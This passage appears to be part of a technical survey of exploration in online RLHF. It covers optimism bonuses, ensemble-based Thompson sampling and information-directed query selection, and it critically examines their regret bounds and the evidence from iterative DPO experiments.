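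The sign is puzzling too. POPO's pruned bonus lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, while this formula raises it, which favours text the model has already produced. The sign may be a misprint. Either way, if DEPO outperforms POPO in experiments, that alone wouldn't show that the uncertainty estimate is useful.

The theorem concerns the version with the theoretical width and assumes that rewards are linear in the features. It bounds the total shortfall in win rate over $T$ rounds by a quantity of order

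$$\sqrt{T}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta} \;+\; e^{O(S)}\, d\,\sqrt{T},$$

where $S$ limits the size of the reward parameters and therefore the largest reward gap. The exponential factor is back, and for the familiar reason: to get from labels to reward gaps, the proof divides by the slope of the sigmoid. It also treats the policy's implicit reward as an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the labels, although the policy comes from an objective that includes the bonus.

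Zhang, Tang and colleagues give a second bound for tasks with diverse comparisons. A task is $\gamma$-diverse if each new comparison is expected to add at least $\gamma$ to $V$ in every direction. The second term then becomes

$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt{d}\,\Big(\sqrt{T/\gamma} + 1/\gamma^2\Big).$$

Under their own assumptions, this can't be the data-adaptive improvement they present it as, except perhaps in logarithmic factors. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so a comparison adds at most 1 to $V$ in total over all $d$ directions. Hence $\gamma$ is at most $1/d$, and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt{T}$, the term it was meant to improve. With 512 features, the extra $1/\gamma^2$ is also at least 262,000.

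### The guarantees side by side

Most of these methods need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to come within $\varepsilon$ of their target, but Li and Yan's moving baseline needs about $1/\varepsilon^{2+\beta}$. The targets also differ between methods. SE-POPO's target is the highest reward without a KL penalty, while DEPO's is a win rate. The table lists the other factors in the number of comparisons, without constants and logarithms. Whenever developers tested their method on language models, the algorithm they tested differed from the one in their main theorem.

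| Method | Main assumptions | Dependence on $\beta$ | Dependence on reward range | Dependence on coverage | What the experiments ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Class contains the ideal policy; bounded log-ratios | No exponential | $e^{4R_{\max}}$ | Coverability of the policy class | Both responses from the current policy |
| VPO | Rewards linear in $d$ features, parameters of size at most $C$ | $e^{2C/\beta}$ | $e^{4C}$ | Ratio of calibration to reference distribution | Rejected responses in place of calibration samples |
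| SELM | Class contains the true reward | Can be exponential in $1/\beta$ | $e^{2R_{\max}}$ | Complexity of the model class | One new response ranked with two from a dataset |
| SE-POPO | Win probabilities linear in $d$ features | Requires $\beta$ well below $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $R_{\max}^7$ | Bounded KL divergence between best and reference policies | Pruned bonus; both responses from the current policy |
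| Moving baseline (Li and Yan) | No prompts; a separate reward for each response | Slower rate as $\beta$ grows | Polynomial | $\kappa^\beta$ in the regret | No experiments |
| DEPO | Rewards linear in $d$ known features | No explicit factor | $e^{O(S)}$ | None required | Rescaled radius; bonus on past pairs only; both responses from the current policy |

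## Keeping a distribution over rewards: Thompson sampling and information-seeking queries

An optimism bonus steers the policy towards a promising explanation of the labels without listing the other explanations that fit. Thompson sampling and information-seeking queries need such a list, or at least a sample from it. In principle Bayes' rule supplies one. Start with a prior $p_0(r)$ over reward functions and multiply it by the probability that each function gives to the labels:

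$$p(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p_0(r) \prod_i \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Nobody can compute this posterior for a reward model with billions of parameters. The usual substitute is an ensemble whose members start from different random weights and learn from the same raters. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how to approximate Thompson sampling with such an ensemble by picking one member at random in each round and acting as if it were right.

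### Many small heads on one backbone

A hundred full copies of a 9-billion-parameter reward model would have 900 billion parameters, so the members of an ensemble for language models share nearly all their parameters. A single transformer, the backbone, turns the prompt and response into a vector, and many small networks, the heads, each turn that vector into a reward. The backbone processes each response only once for all the heads.

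An epistemic neural network generalizes this idea to a reward model $r(x,y \mid z)$ with an extra input $z$, called the epistemic index. Each value of $z$ gives one complete reward function, so drawing $z$ at random is like drawing a reward function from the posterior. In an ensemble, $z$ is the number of the head.

Random starting weights make the heads differ at first, but training can erase the differences even where there are no labels to justify it. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, prevent this with a penalty. They put ten heads on a frozen copy of Google's small Gemini Nano model and minimise

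$$\lambda\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|_2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_i -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+ \mid z) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^- \mid z)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ holds the random starting weights. Each head has to fit the labels but otherwise stays near its own starting point.

Asghari and colleagues use fixed random networks instead. On top of the Gemma backbone, their 2026 reward model has

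- one point-estimate head, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units,
- 100 prior networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, whose random weights never change, and
- 100 differential networks, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which do learn.

Index 0 gives the point estimate. For an index $z$ from 1 to 100, the model adds the outputs of prior network $z$ and differential network $z$ to that estimate. Asghari and colleagues say the extra parameters make up well under 5% of the total.

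Suppose one prior network rates response A 1 higher than response B, and another rates it 1 lower. If raters label A and B equally good, the corresponding differential networks learn differences of $-1$ and $+1$, which cancel the disagreement. For responses unlike any that raters have compared, the differential networks have learned nothing relevant, so the random disagreement remains.

Each round of 64 prompts updates the system in this order:

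1. The current policy writes sixteen candidates for each prompt, and the ensemble determines which two go to the rater.
2. The new labels train the point-estimate head and the backbone together.
3. With the backbone frozen, the same labels train each differential network separately.
4. The point estimate trains the policy.

The prior networks' weights are fixed, but the scores they give a particular text can still drift, because the networks take the backbone's vector as input and step 2 changes the backbone.

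### Three rules for choosing a pair

Given $N$ candidate responses to a prompt, passive exploration sends any two of them to the rater. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare it with three active rules.

**Boltzmann sampling** needs only a single reward estimate $r$. It draws two different candidates with probabilities proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$. The choice is nearly uniform at a high temperature $\tau$ and becomes more concentrated as $\tau$ falls, until the method nearly always picks the two candidates with the highest estimates.

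**Double Thompson sampling** draws a head at random and takes the candidate that head scores highest. It then repeats this to choose an opponent. If both draws give the same candidate, it redraws the opponent up to 30 times, and if they all give that same candidate, it picks an opponent at random.

**The maximum-variance rule**, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax, computes every head's predicted probability that one candidate beats another, for every pair. It selects the pair

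$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid z) - r(x,y' \mid z)\big)\Big].$$

A small example shows how the rules differ. Three heads score three candidates as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Head 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Head 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

The scores give these predictions for each pair:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins (heads 1, 2, 3) | Variance |
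|---|---|---|
| A–B | 55%, 52%, 55% | 0.0001 |
| A–C | 88%, 27%, 75% | 0.069 |
| B–C | 86%, 25%, 71% | 0.067 |

The maximum-variance rule sends A and C to the rater. Double Thompson sampling does the same, because heads 1 and 3 score A highest, head 2 scores C highest, and no head scores B highest. Boltzmann sampling on the average scores, with a temperature of 0.1, instead selects A and B 99.5% of the time.

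That choice would waste the label. Suppose each head is equally likely to be right. If the rater prefers C to A, the probability that head 2 is right rises from 33% to 66%, and if the rater prefers A, it falls to 14%. A label on A and B changes this probability by about one percentage point. A label on A and C gives about 0.22 bits of information about which head is right, while a label on A and B gives about 0.0004 bits. The variance is an easily computed proxy for this information.

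### Finding the best response or learning the reward

The maximum-variance rule and double Thompson sampling agree in this example, but double Thompson sampling compares responses that might be the best, while the maximum-variance rule selects the comparison that would be most informative for the reward model. Dwaracherla and colleagues see this as a possible weakness of the maximum-variance rule, since it can use labels to determine exactly how bad a poor response is.

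If we add a fourth candidate, D, with scores of 0.5, −3 and −3, the maximum-variance rule now sends C and D to the rater. The heads disagree strongly about whether D beats C, and the variance for that pair is 0.139, twice that of A–C. But every head scores D below A, so D can't be the best response if any of the heads is right.

Before any label, A has a 67% probability of being the best response. A remains the most likely best response whichever way the rater judges C against D, so picking the best response after that label would still be right 67% of the time. A label on A–C raises that to 79%. Double Thompson sampling still selects A–C, because no head scores D highest.

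The comparison slightly understates the value of the maximum-variance rule, because a reward model also has to score responses to other prompts, and learning why D is bad could help it do that.

Double Thompson sampling wastes labels in a different way. Suppose half the heads score A above B by 0.1, the other half score B above A by 0.1, and all of them score everything else far lower. Double Thompson sampling keeps comparing A with B, although choosing the wrong one would barely reduce the reward. The variance for this pair is only 0.0006, so the maximum-variance rule would soon switch to other pairs.

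Dwaracherla and colleagues favoured double Thompson sampling in 2024, but the 2026 system from an overlapping team uses the maximum-variance rule. One possible reason is that the earlier work drew its candidates from a fixed language model. If the policy improves during training, it generates fewer bad responses, so the maximum-variance rule is less likely to waste labels on them.

### SEA: one algorithm for users and for paid raters

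In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the right rule depends on who provides the labels. They treat online RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit, where the learner chooses two responses to a prompt and observes only which one is preferred. Their method, SEA, covers two versions of this problem.

In one version, the comparisons come from people using the product, as when ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Both answers should be good, so the learner tries to keep the total regret low. With $y^\star$ as the best response, the regret of one comparison is

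$$r(x,y^\star) - \tfrac12\big(r(x,y) + r(x,y')\big).$$

In the other version, paid raters compare the responses. They can read bad responses without harm, so only the quality of the final policy matters. Bandit researchers call this setting best-arm identification.

SEA chooses the first response by Thompson sampling for both users and paid raters. For users, it chooses the opponent by another Thompson draw. For paid raters, it chooses the opponent whose comparison with the first response has the highest variance across the heads. In the four-candidate example, the paid-rater rule compares A with C two-thirds of the time and C with D one-third of the time, a compromise between the other two rules. Liu and colleagues add the variance step because pure Thompson sampling can keep trying a response that is confidently good but not the best, and leave better ones unexplored.

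The exact version of this algorithm can't run on a language model, for three reasons. The posterior over rewards is intractable. Finding the response with the highest drawn reward would mean searching every possible text. And even a perfect posterior over rewards is not a model that writes responses. SEA replaces each step with an approximation:

- Randomly picking one of several heads on a frozen transformer replaces drawing from the posterior. A penalty keeps each head near its starting weights. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of the penalty, which would push the heads away from those weights, but the surrounding text makes clear that this is a slip.)
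- The current policy writes a set of candidates, and SEA searches only among these.
- DPO or a similar loss trains the policy on the raters' labels, mixed with extra labels that randomly chosen heads produce at no cost.

SEA has to train the policy as it goes because its search can only choose among the candidates the policy generates. If these always came from the original model, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' work, the best candidate could never be much better than what that model occasionally produces. SEA also works with several training losses because it explores through its choice of pairs, whereas XPO's bonus depends on the form of the DPO loss.

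The extra labels are meant to make the policy generate responses that individual heads score highly, so that the search is more likely to find them. They may not do this, because a single policy trained on labels from many heads learns the heads' average preference. In the three-head example, A beats C 63% of the time on average, so the extra labels make C rarer, even though head 2 scores it far above the other responses. Keeping C among the candidates would require a separate policy for each head, or at least a policy that also takes the head's index as input.

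Like any method that picks from sampled candidates, SEA can still miss rare responses. Exact Thompson sampling could select a response that the policy generates one time in a million as soon as one plausible reward function scored it highest, but SEA can select it only if it is among the policy's samples.

### Why random draws can replace a bonus

The proofs for Thompson sampling rest on a simple observation. Let $r_t$ be the reward function that the learner draws from the posterior, $y_t$ its best response, $r$ the true reward function and $y^\star$ the truly best response. If the prior is right, then, given the labels so far, $r_t$ and $r$ have the same distribution. The best attainable reward is therefore the same on average under both, and the expected shortfall satisfies

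$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y^\star) - r(y_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t(y_t) - r(y_t)\big].$$

The right side is a prediction error on the response the learner wrote, which raters' labels can correct. An optimism bonus achieves the same thing by keeping the estimate from almost ever being too low, while Thompson sampling needs the estimate to be high enough only on average.

"On average" includes an average over the prior. For one particular, unlucky reward function, random draws can explore too little. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example of this and fixes it by favouring reward functions that promise a high maximum. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapt the fix to comparisons. They draw each reward function from a distribution proportional to

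$$p_0(r)\, \exp\Big(-\eta \sum_i \ell_i(r) + \mu \sum_i \big[\max_y r(x_i,y) - r(x_i,y'_i)\big]\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the usual loss on comparison $i$ and $y'_i$ is the response that the other draw chose. The last sum is the recipe for optimism again, now as a tilt in the posterior. Under their settings, with rewards between −1 and 1 and 10,000 comparisons, a reward function that promises 1 more than another in every round ends up favoured by an extra factor of about 40.

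### What the regret bounds assume

Early results covered only small problems. According to Li, Zhao and Gu, a 2016 version of double Thompson sampling has regret of order $K^2\log T$ for $K$ options over $T$ rounds, but it counts wins for every pair, so the options must stay the same throughout. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Novoseller and colleagues, presents a method for problems with several steps. The method draws two policies from the posterior, asks for a comparison of what they do, and updates the posterior. Its guarantee requires finite sets of states and actions.

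Li, Zhao and Gu avoid these limits by assuming that the reward is linear in $d$ known features. Their regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The full bound also contains a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ limits the size of the rewards, and a leading constant of 10. With ten features, $B = 1$ and a uniform prior, it takes about 4.5 million comparisons for the bound to fall below the largest possible regret.

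The method draws approximate samples from its posterior using Langevin sampling, which runs gradient descent with random noise added to every step. In simulations with 32 options and up to 15 features, it had much lower regret over 2,500 rounds than several upper-confidence methods. It also did well without the feel-good term, which suggests that the unlucky cases this term guards against are uncommon.

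Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, drop the linearity assumption. Their algorithm draws a function that predicts the total future reward of each step, follows the best policy for that function, and compares the result with the previous round's policy. The moving baseline of Li and Yan uses the same opponent. The regret is of order

$$H\,\kappa\,\sqrt{d_{\text{BE}}\, T \log \mathcal{N}},$$

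where $H$ is the number of steps, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the function class, and $d_{\text{BE}}$ is a version of the eluder dimension for problems with several steps.

The factor $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the range of possible reward differences. Feng and Fu give its value as 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but it must be at least 4, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. By their definition, $\kappa$ is about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. The exponential dependence on the reward range therefore remains.

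Their other assumptions are also demanding. The function class must contain every posterior average that could arise during training and be closed under the equation that links each step's value to the next. Feng and Fu acknowledge that expanding even a finite class to meet these conditions can make it so large that the regret grows in proportion to $T$, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

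### Adding information to the objective

Information-directed sampling doesn't rely on random draws to explore. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, choose the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{value of } \pi\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, I(\pi),$$

where $I(\pi)$ is the mutual information between the unknown environment and the data that $\pi$ would produce, in other words the expected reduction in uncertainty. Unlike the maximum-variance rule, this objective also counts expected reward, so it has a reason to avoid responses that are informative but bad. (Asghari and colleagues call their method "information-directed exploration", but its query rule has no reward term.)

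Computing $I(\pi)$ exactly is impractical. To keep their bound manageable, Qi and colleagues group similar environments and try to learn only which group contains the true one, but the groups are hard to construct. Their approximate version skips the grouping and adds a bonus to each step's reward, proportional to how much the plausible environments differ from their average. Standard algorithms such as PPO can then maximise the total. They prove that the approximation has regret of the same order.

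For a single-step problem with $d$ features, the regret is at most about $2\sqrt{dT\log K} + T_0$, where $K$ measures the size of the class and $T_0$ doesn't depend on $T$. Qi and colleagues quote an earlier Thompson sampling bound by Wu and Sun as growing like $d^{17/2}\sqrt{T}$, and $d^{17/2}$ is about 316 million with ten features. The new bound looks much better, but they acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable, because Wu and Sun bound the regret for every environment instead of on average over a prior, and also limit the number of labels.

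Qi and colleagues' bound has no factor for the slope of the sigmoid because they assume that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true environment. The theorem applies only when $T$ exceeds a threshold $T_0$, by which point this has happened. The theorem doesn't give the size of $T_0$, which may be exponentially large because raters always compare the new policy with the same baseline policy, and that baseline can be weak. Comparisons also can't reveal a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, so the posterior can concentrate on one environment only if the prior fixes that constant.

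The information term measures what the learner would find out from seeing the rewards directly, but raters reveal only which response they prefer. The regret also leaves out the baseline's responses, so we can't use the bound to judge what users would experience if they were the raters.

| Result | Opponent | Regret, without logarithms | What can't be computed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and Gu | Independent second draw | $e^B d\sqrt{T}$ | Draws from the posterior |
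| Feng and Fu | Previous round's policy | $H\kappa\sqrt{d_{\text{BE}}\,T\log\mathcal{N}}$ | The posterior over value functions |
| Qi and colleagues, single step | Fixed baseline policy | $2\sqrt{dT\log K} + T_0$ | The posterior and the information term |

All three results measure reward without a KL penalty, so the regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ rather than $\log T$. They also assume exact posteriors, so none covers using an ensemble of heads to choose among sampled candidates.

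### When the heads agree for the wrong reason

Disagreement between heads is a good measure of uncertainty only if the heads can differ wherever they might be wrong. Heads on a shared backbone all score a response from the same vector. If the backbone produces nearly the same vector for a correct proof and a subtly flawed one, every head gives the two proofs nearly the same score. The variance of the score difference across heads is then close to zero, as it is for two responses that mean the same thing, even though a careful rater would strongly prefer the correct proof.

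There is evidence that this happens in ensembles of language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble of reward models and requested labels where its members disagreed. This worked no better than requesting labels at random. The disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to all the members starting from the same language model. They fine-tuned complete models, which can learn to represent responses differently. Small heads on a shared backbone can differ less, so they might do worse, but the experiment didn't test them.

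Dwaracherla and colleagues tested last-layer heads more directly, with favourable results. They checked how well their ten heads predicted labels jointly as well as one at a time, because joint predictions can separate epistemic uncertainty from noise and single predictions can't. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the ensemble predicts that two raters would agree 82% of the time, whereas a model that rates the two responses equally good predicts 50%. After training on 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble predicted individual labels about as well as a single head did, but was much better at joint predictions. The heads' disagreement was therefore informative, at least for responses like those in the test.

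Adding more heads doesn't correct an error that they share. Suppose each head scores a response 0.5 too high, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 100 heads reduces the noise to 0.05 but leaves the shared error at 0.5. The spread among the heads doesn't reveal the shared error, because it would be the same if that error were 5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average reward.

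Making the ensemble members more diverse helps somewhat. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members also differ in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* summarises the evidence as favouring separate pretraining, but some failures still appeared in every member. Pretraining a hundred base models would also cost far more than the labels it might save.

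If every head overrates a response, double Thompson sampling keeps selecting it, raters keep rejecting it, and their labels correct the error. If every head underrates a response, double Thompson sampling almost never selects it, so few labels can correct the error. The maximum-variance rule tends to miss both kinds of error because it avoids pairs on which the heads agree. Random selection can catch both, since each of the 120 possible pairs among sixteen candidates has the same chance of going to a rater, however confident the reward model is. A system could keep some of this protection by choosing a small share of its pairs at random.

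Heads can also come to agree too soon. Dwaracherla, Asghari, Liu and their colleagues all train every head on the same labels, so the heads differ only in their random starting points. Suppose an ensemble estimates a single parameter, the prior and the measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and each member minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from its random start. After 99 measurements, the correct posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the members' estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.01. Xu and colleagues describe a standard remedy: train each member on its own random resample of the data. This matters most for Thompson sampling, which stops exploring once the heads agree. The maximum-variance rule only ranks pairs, so it can still find the less-explored ones when all the variances are too small.

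## Experiments that add a bonus to iterative DPO

Researchers have tested XPO, SE-POPO, GEB and DEPO in nearly the same way. They start from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and run three rounds of iterative DPO, following the pipeline of Dong and colleagues. In each round, the current model writes two responses to every prompt in a large batch, a reward model chooses between them in place of a human rater, and DPO trains the model on those choices. The prompts are everyday requests, mostly from the public UltraFeedback collection. The control is the same run without the bonus, which amounts to passive exploration.

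This design limits how much the bonus can affect the results. In the first round, both runs train on responses from the same starting model, so the bonus changes the loss but not the data. Xie et al. and Chen et al. also omit the bonus in the third round, so exploration can help only through the responses the model generates in the second and third rounds.

### Scores on chat benchmarks

After three rounds, XPO scored 29.35% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.33% for passive DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests that a language model also judges, XPO scored 27.2% and passive DPO 24.9%. XPO was slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first round and took the lead in the second, as one would expect if the gain came from better data. However, Xie and colleagues warn that changing only the random seed can move these win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead on either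 benchmark.

Their other results, on nine academic benchmarks, are close to a tie. XPO averaged 59.61 and passive DPO 59.47, with XPO ahead on five benchmarks and behind on four. The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where passive DPO fell from 77.79% after the first round to 72.93% after the third, while XPO finished at 75.97%. That drop did not recur when Chen and colleagues ran both methods, with passive DPO finishing at 77.55% and XPO at 78.24%.

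Xie and colleagues also claim that XPO saves data, because it performed comparably to a model by Dong and colleagues that used four times as many generated responses. Dong and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. Their model scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1% on Arena-Hard. But passive DPO with two responses per prompt also beat it on Arena-Hard, so the comparison provides little evidence about the bonus's effect.

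Later methods report larger gains. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores after three rounds, starting from essentially the same Llama model.

| Experiment | Passive DPO | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 27.33% | XPO 29.35% |
| Chen and colleagues | 36.10% | XPO 38.23%, SE-POPO 40.12% |
| Zhang, Tang and colleagues | 36.14% | XPO 38.23%, POPO 40.13%, DEPO 41.56% |
| Li and colleagues | 25.72% | GEB 24.90% to 28.27% |

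The passive scores differ by up to 10 points, about twice the largest gain from any bonus. The experiments used different reward models as raters. Chen and colleagues also reset the reference policy after every round, while Xie and colleagues kept it fixed. Choices like these seem to matter more than adding a bonus to the loss.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that SELM raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 16.24 points for Zephyr-7B-SFT and 11.75 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a small ranking model called PairRM as the rater. Both gains are over the starting model, so they include whatever iterative DPO would have achieved without the bonus. In the XPO experiments, passive DPO alone gained 18 points over its starting model. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that SELM beats iterative DPO in direct comparisons.

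Cen and colleagues tested VPO on summarizing Reddit posts, answering science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, and solving small synthetic bandit problems. They report improved performance, but these results can't be compared with the others because the tasks differ.

### What happened when a rival group ran the earlier methods

Li and colleagues provide the most independent check of SELM, XPO and VPO among these papers. They ran all three in one pipeline on Llama and Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, with another reward model as the rater. For each prompt in a held-out part of UltraFeedback, they sampled 64 responses from the trained model and compared them with the starting model's. The table shows how often the trained model won.

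| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Passive DPO | 73.11% | 78.42% |
| SELM | 74.19% | 77.56% |
| XPO | 72.40% | 79.71% |
| VPO | 71.61% | 78.57% |
| GEB with $-\pi$ | 74.34% | 81.00% |
| GEB with $1/\pi$ | 74.76% | 80.00% |
| GEB with $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 74.98% | 79.71% |

The earlier bonuses showed no consistent benefit. XPO scored higher than passive DPO on Mistral but lower on Llama, while SELM did the opposite. VPO scored about the same as passive DPO on Mistral and 1.5 points lower on Llama. On average, the three methods scored 0.1 points below passive DPO.

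This is weak evidence against the earlier methods, because each of their scores comes from one run and the group had its own method to promote. When Li and colleagues repeated passive DPO five times, its win rate had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on Llama and 1.3 on Mistral. The differences between the earlier methods are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

The same experiments support one theoretical claim more clearly. Li and colleagues had proved that the uncorrected recipe for a bonus pulls the policy towards the reference under penalties other than the usual KL. When they trained both models with that recipe under two such penalties, it did worse than no bonus in three of the four cases, by 1.2 to 3.6 points.

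Zhang, Tang and colleagues also list scores for passive DPO, XPO and POPO, their name for Chen and colleagues' method. These scores match those of Chen and colleagues almost to the last digit, including 38.23 for XPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.21 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely, since seeds alone can move a score by points. It is safer to treat the two papers as sharing one set of baseline results than to count the experiments by Zhang, Tang and colleagues as a second rerun.

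### Noise, tuning and the missing control

The best evidence that a bonus can improve the trained model comes from repeated runs of GEB. Averaged over five runs each, the win rate rose from 77.49% without a bonus to between 79.60% and 80.60% on Mistral, and from 72.89% to between 73.90% and 74.55% on Llama. The experiments covered three bonuses under three penalties on two models, and 13 of the 18 differences from the passive baseline were statistically significant at the 5% level. Results on other tests were more mixed. For example, one bonus scored below passive DPO on AlpacaEval 2 under the KL penalty.

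The bonus also changes how the model learns from the data it has, so better scores don't prove that exploration helped. GEB's bonus applies only to rejected responses, which the DPO loss already makes less likely, so some of the gain may come from lowering their probability further. When Li and colleagues applied the bonus to all responses, its lead over passive DPO on Mistral shrank from 1.3–2.6 points to 1.1–1.4.

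To separate the two effects, developers could use plain DPO to train two fresh copies of the starting model, one on the comparisons from an exploring run and the other on those from a passive run. If exploration had found more informative responses, the first copy should do better. None of the experiments on XPO, SE-POPO, GEB and DEPO includes this test.

Tuning also favors the methods with a bonus, since passive DPO has no bonus weight to tune. Chen and colleagues tried five weights and chose among them by performance on AlpacaEval, where they also report results. If the five settings were equally good and random variation between runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five would score about 1.7 points above a typical run. That could account for most of XPO's 2.1-point lead in their experiment, but less than half of SE-POPO's 4.0-point lead.

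DEPO's results depend on its settings. On the AlpacaEval prompts, with the training rater as judge, it beat the starting model 92.8% of the time, against 92.4% for POPO. But Zhang, Tang and colleagues got DEPO's 92.8% with $\beta = 0.03$, while Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for POPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, DEPO's win rate was 92.3% and its average reward was 0.59, compared with 92.4% and 0.60 for POPO. If the POPO figures do come from Chen and colleagues' setup, DEPO has no advantage on this test at the same $\beta$.

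Its response to the bonus weight $\alpha$ is also odd. The table shows results on held-out prompts. $T$ is the number of rounds in the theorem, and the first row is passive DPO.

| Bonus weight | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | −2.36 |
| $\sqrt{T}/10$ | 72.2% | −3.89 |
| $\sqrt{T}/2$ | 73.5% | −2.33 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 74.1% | −1.94 |
| $2\sqrt{T}$ | 72.4% | −3.54 |

With a weak bonus, DEPO's average reward was 1.5 lower than with passive training, a drop several times the size of its best gain. The two results should be close, because DEPO turns into plain DPO as the bonus weight approaches zero. Either results vary between runs by far more than the published spreads of 0.1 to 0.4, or the passive run differed in something other than the bonus.

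Zhang, Tang and colleagues also varied the size of the uncertainty estimate inside the bonus and found that a middle value of 0.02 worked best. They did not test zero, which would have shown whether tracking past comparisons helps.

### Tests where good answers are rare

According to the theory, a bonus should matter most when the starting model seldom writes the best responses. Everyday chat prompts may be a poor test of this, because a capable model often answers them decently. Li and colleagues therefore took 17,000 math problems and discarded any that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts, which left 12,000 harder ones. A program checked the answers, and each training pair contained one correct and one wrong response. They measured Pass@16, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts is correct.

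| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive DPO | 89.80% | 57.78% | 23.23% | 56.94% |
| GEB with $-\pi$ | 92.80% | 64.59% | 28.23% | 61.87% |
| GEB with $1/\pi$ | 93.00% | 65.78% | 29.48% | 62.75% |
| GEB with $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 92.80% | 64.59% | 29.38% | 62.26% |

All three bonuses produce average gains of 5 to 6 points, which are larger than the gains on chat prompts. The AIME results are weak evidence, since that competition has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to fewer than two of them. The gains on OlympiadBench are stronger evidence because it is a larger collection of competition problems.

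The experiment's results fit the theory only loosely. The filter removes easy problems but doesn't select extremely hard ones. If the model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, the problem still has a 49% chance of staying in. And since every pair needs a correct response, a problem contributes nothing until the model has solved it at least once. The experiment therefore covers answers that are somewhat rare, but much more common than the one-in-a-million responses for which the proven benefit is greatest.

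Pass@16 also rewards variety directly. Suppose one model solves every problem in 10% of its attempts, and another solves half the problems in 20% of its attempts and never solves the rest. Both are right 10% of the time on a single attempt, but their Pass@16 scores are 81% and 49%. A bonus could therefore raise Pass@16 just by keeping the policy's responses varied, without improving a typical answer. The results don't include single-attempt accuracy on these problems, but Li and colleagues did measure accuracy on MATH-500 in the chat experiment. There, GEB scored 68.4% to 71.0% under the KL penalty, against 67.6% for passive DPO.

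To test DEPO on programming, Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench problems. In each pair of programs, they marked the one that passed more tests as preferred. The table shows how often the model solved a held-out problem in one attempt.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Passive DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
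| XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO's lead over passive DPO is 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones. Relative to the passive score, the lead is largest on medium problems. If it came from finding rare solutions, it would probably be largest on hard ones. The bonus may help only when good programs are rare but the model can still generate them. Alternatively, DEPO may simply train better in this setup. XPO and POPO lead passive DPO by less than 1 point at every level of difficulty.

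The results match theory most clearly in a toy problem. Li and colleagues gave a policy 1,000 options, with the best one in a region that it rarely sampled, and ran 5,000 rounds of 32 comparisons. Passive DPO settled on a worse option, while all three GEB bonuses led the policy to the best one. Each option has its own parameter, so the policy can't generalize from one option to another as a language model can.

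### Whether the responses become more novel

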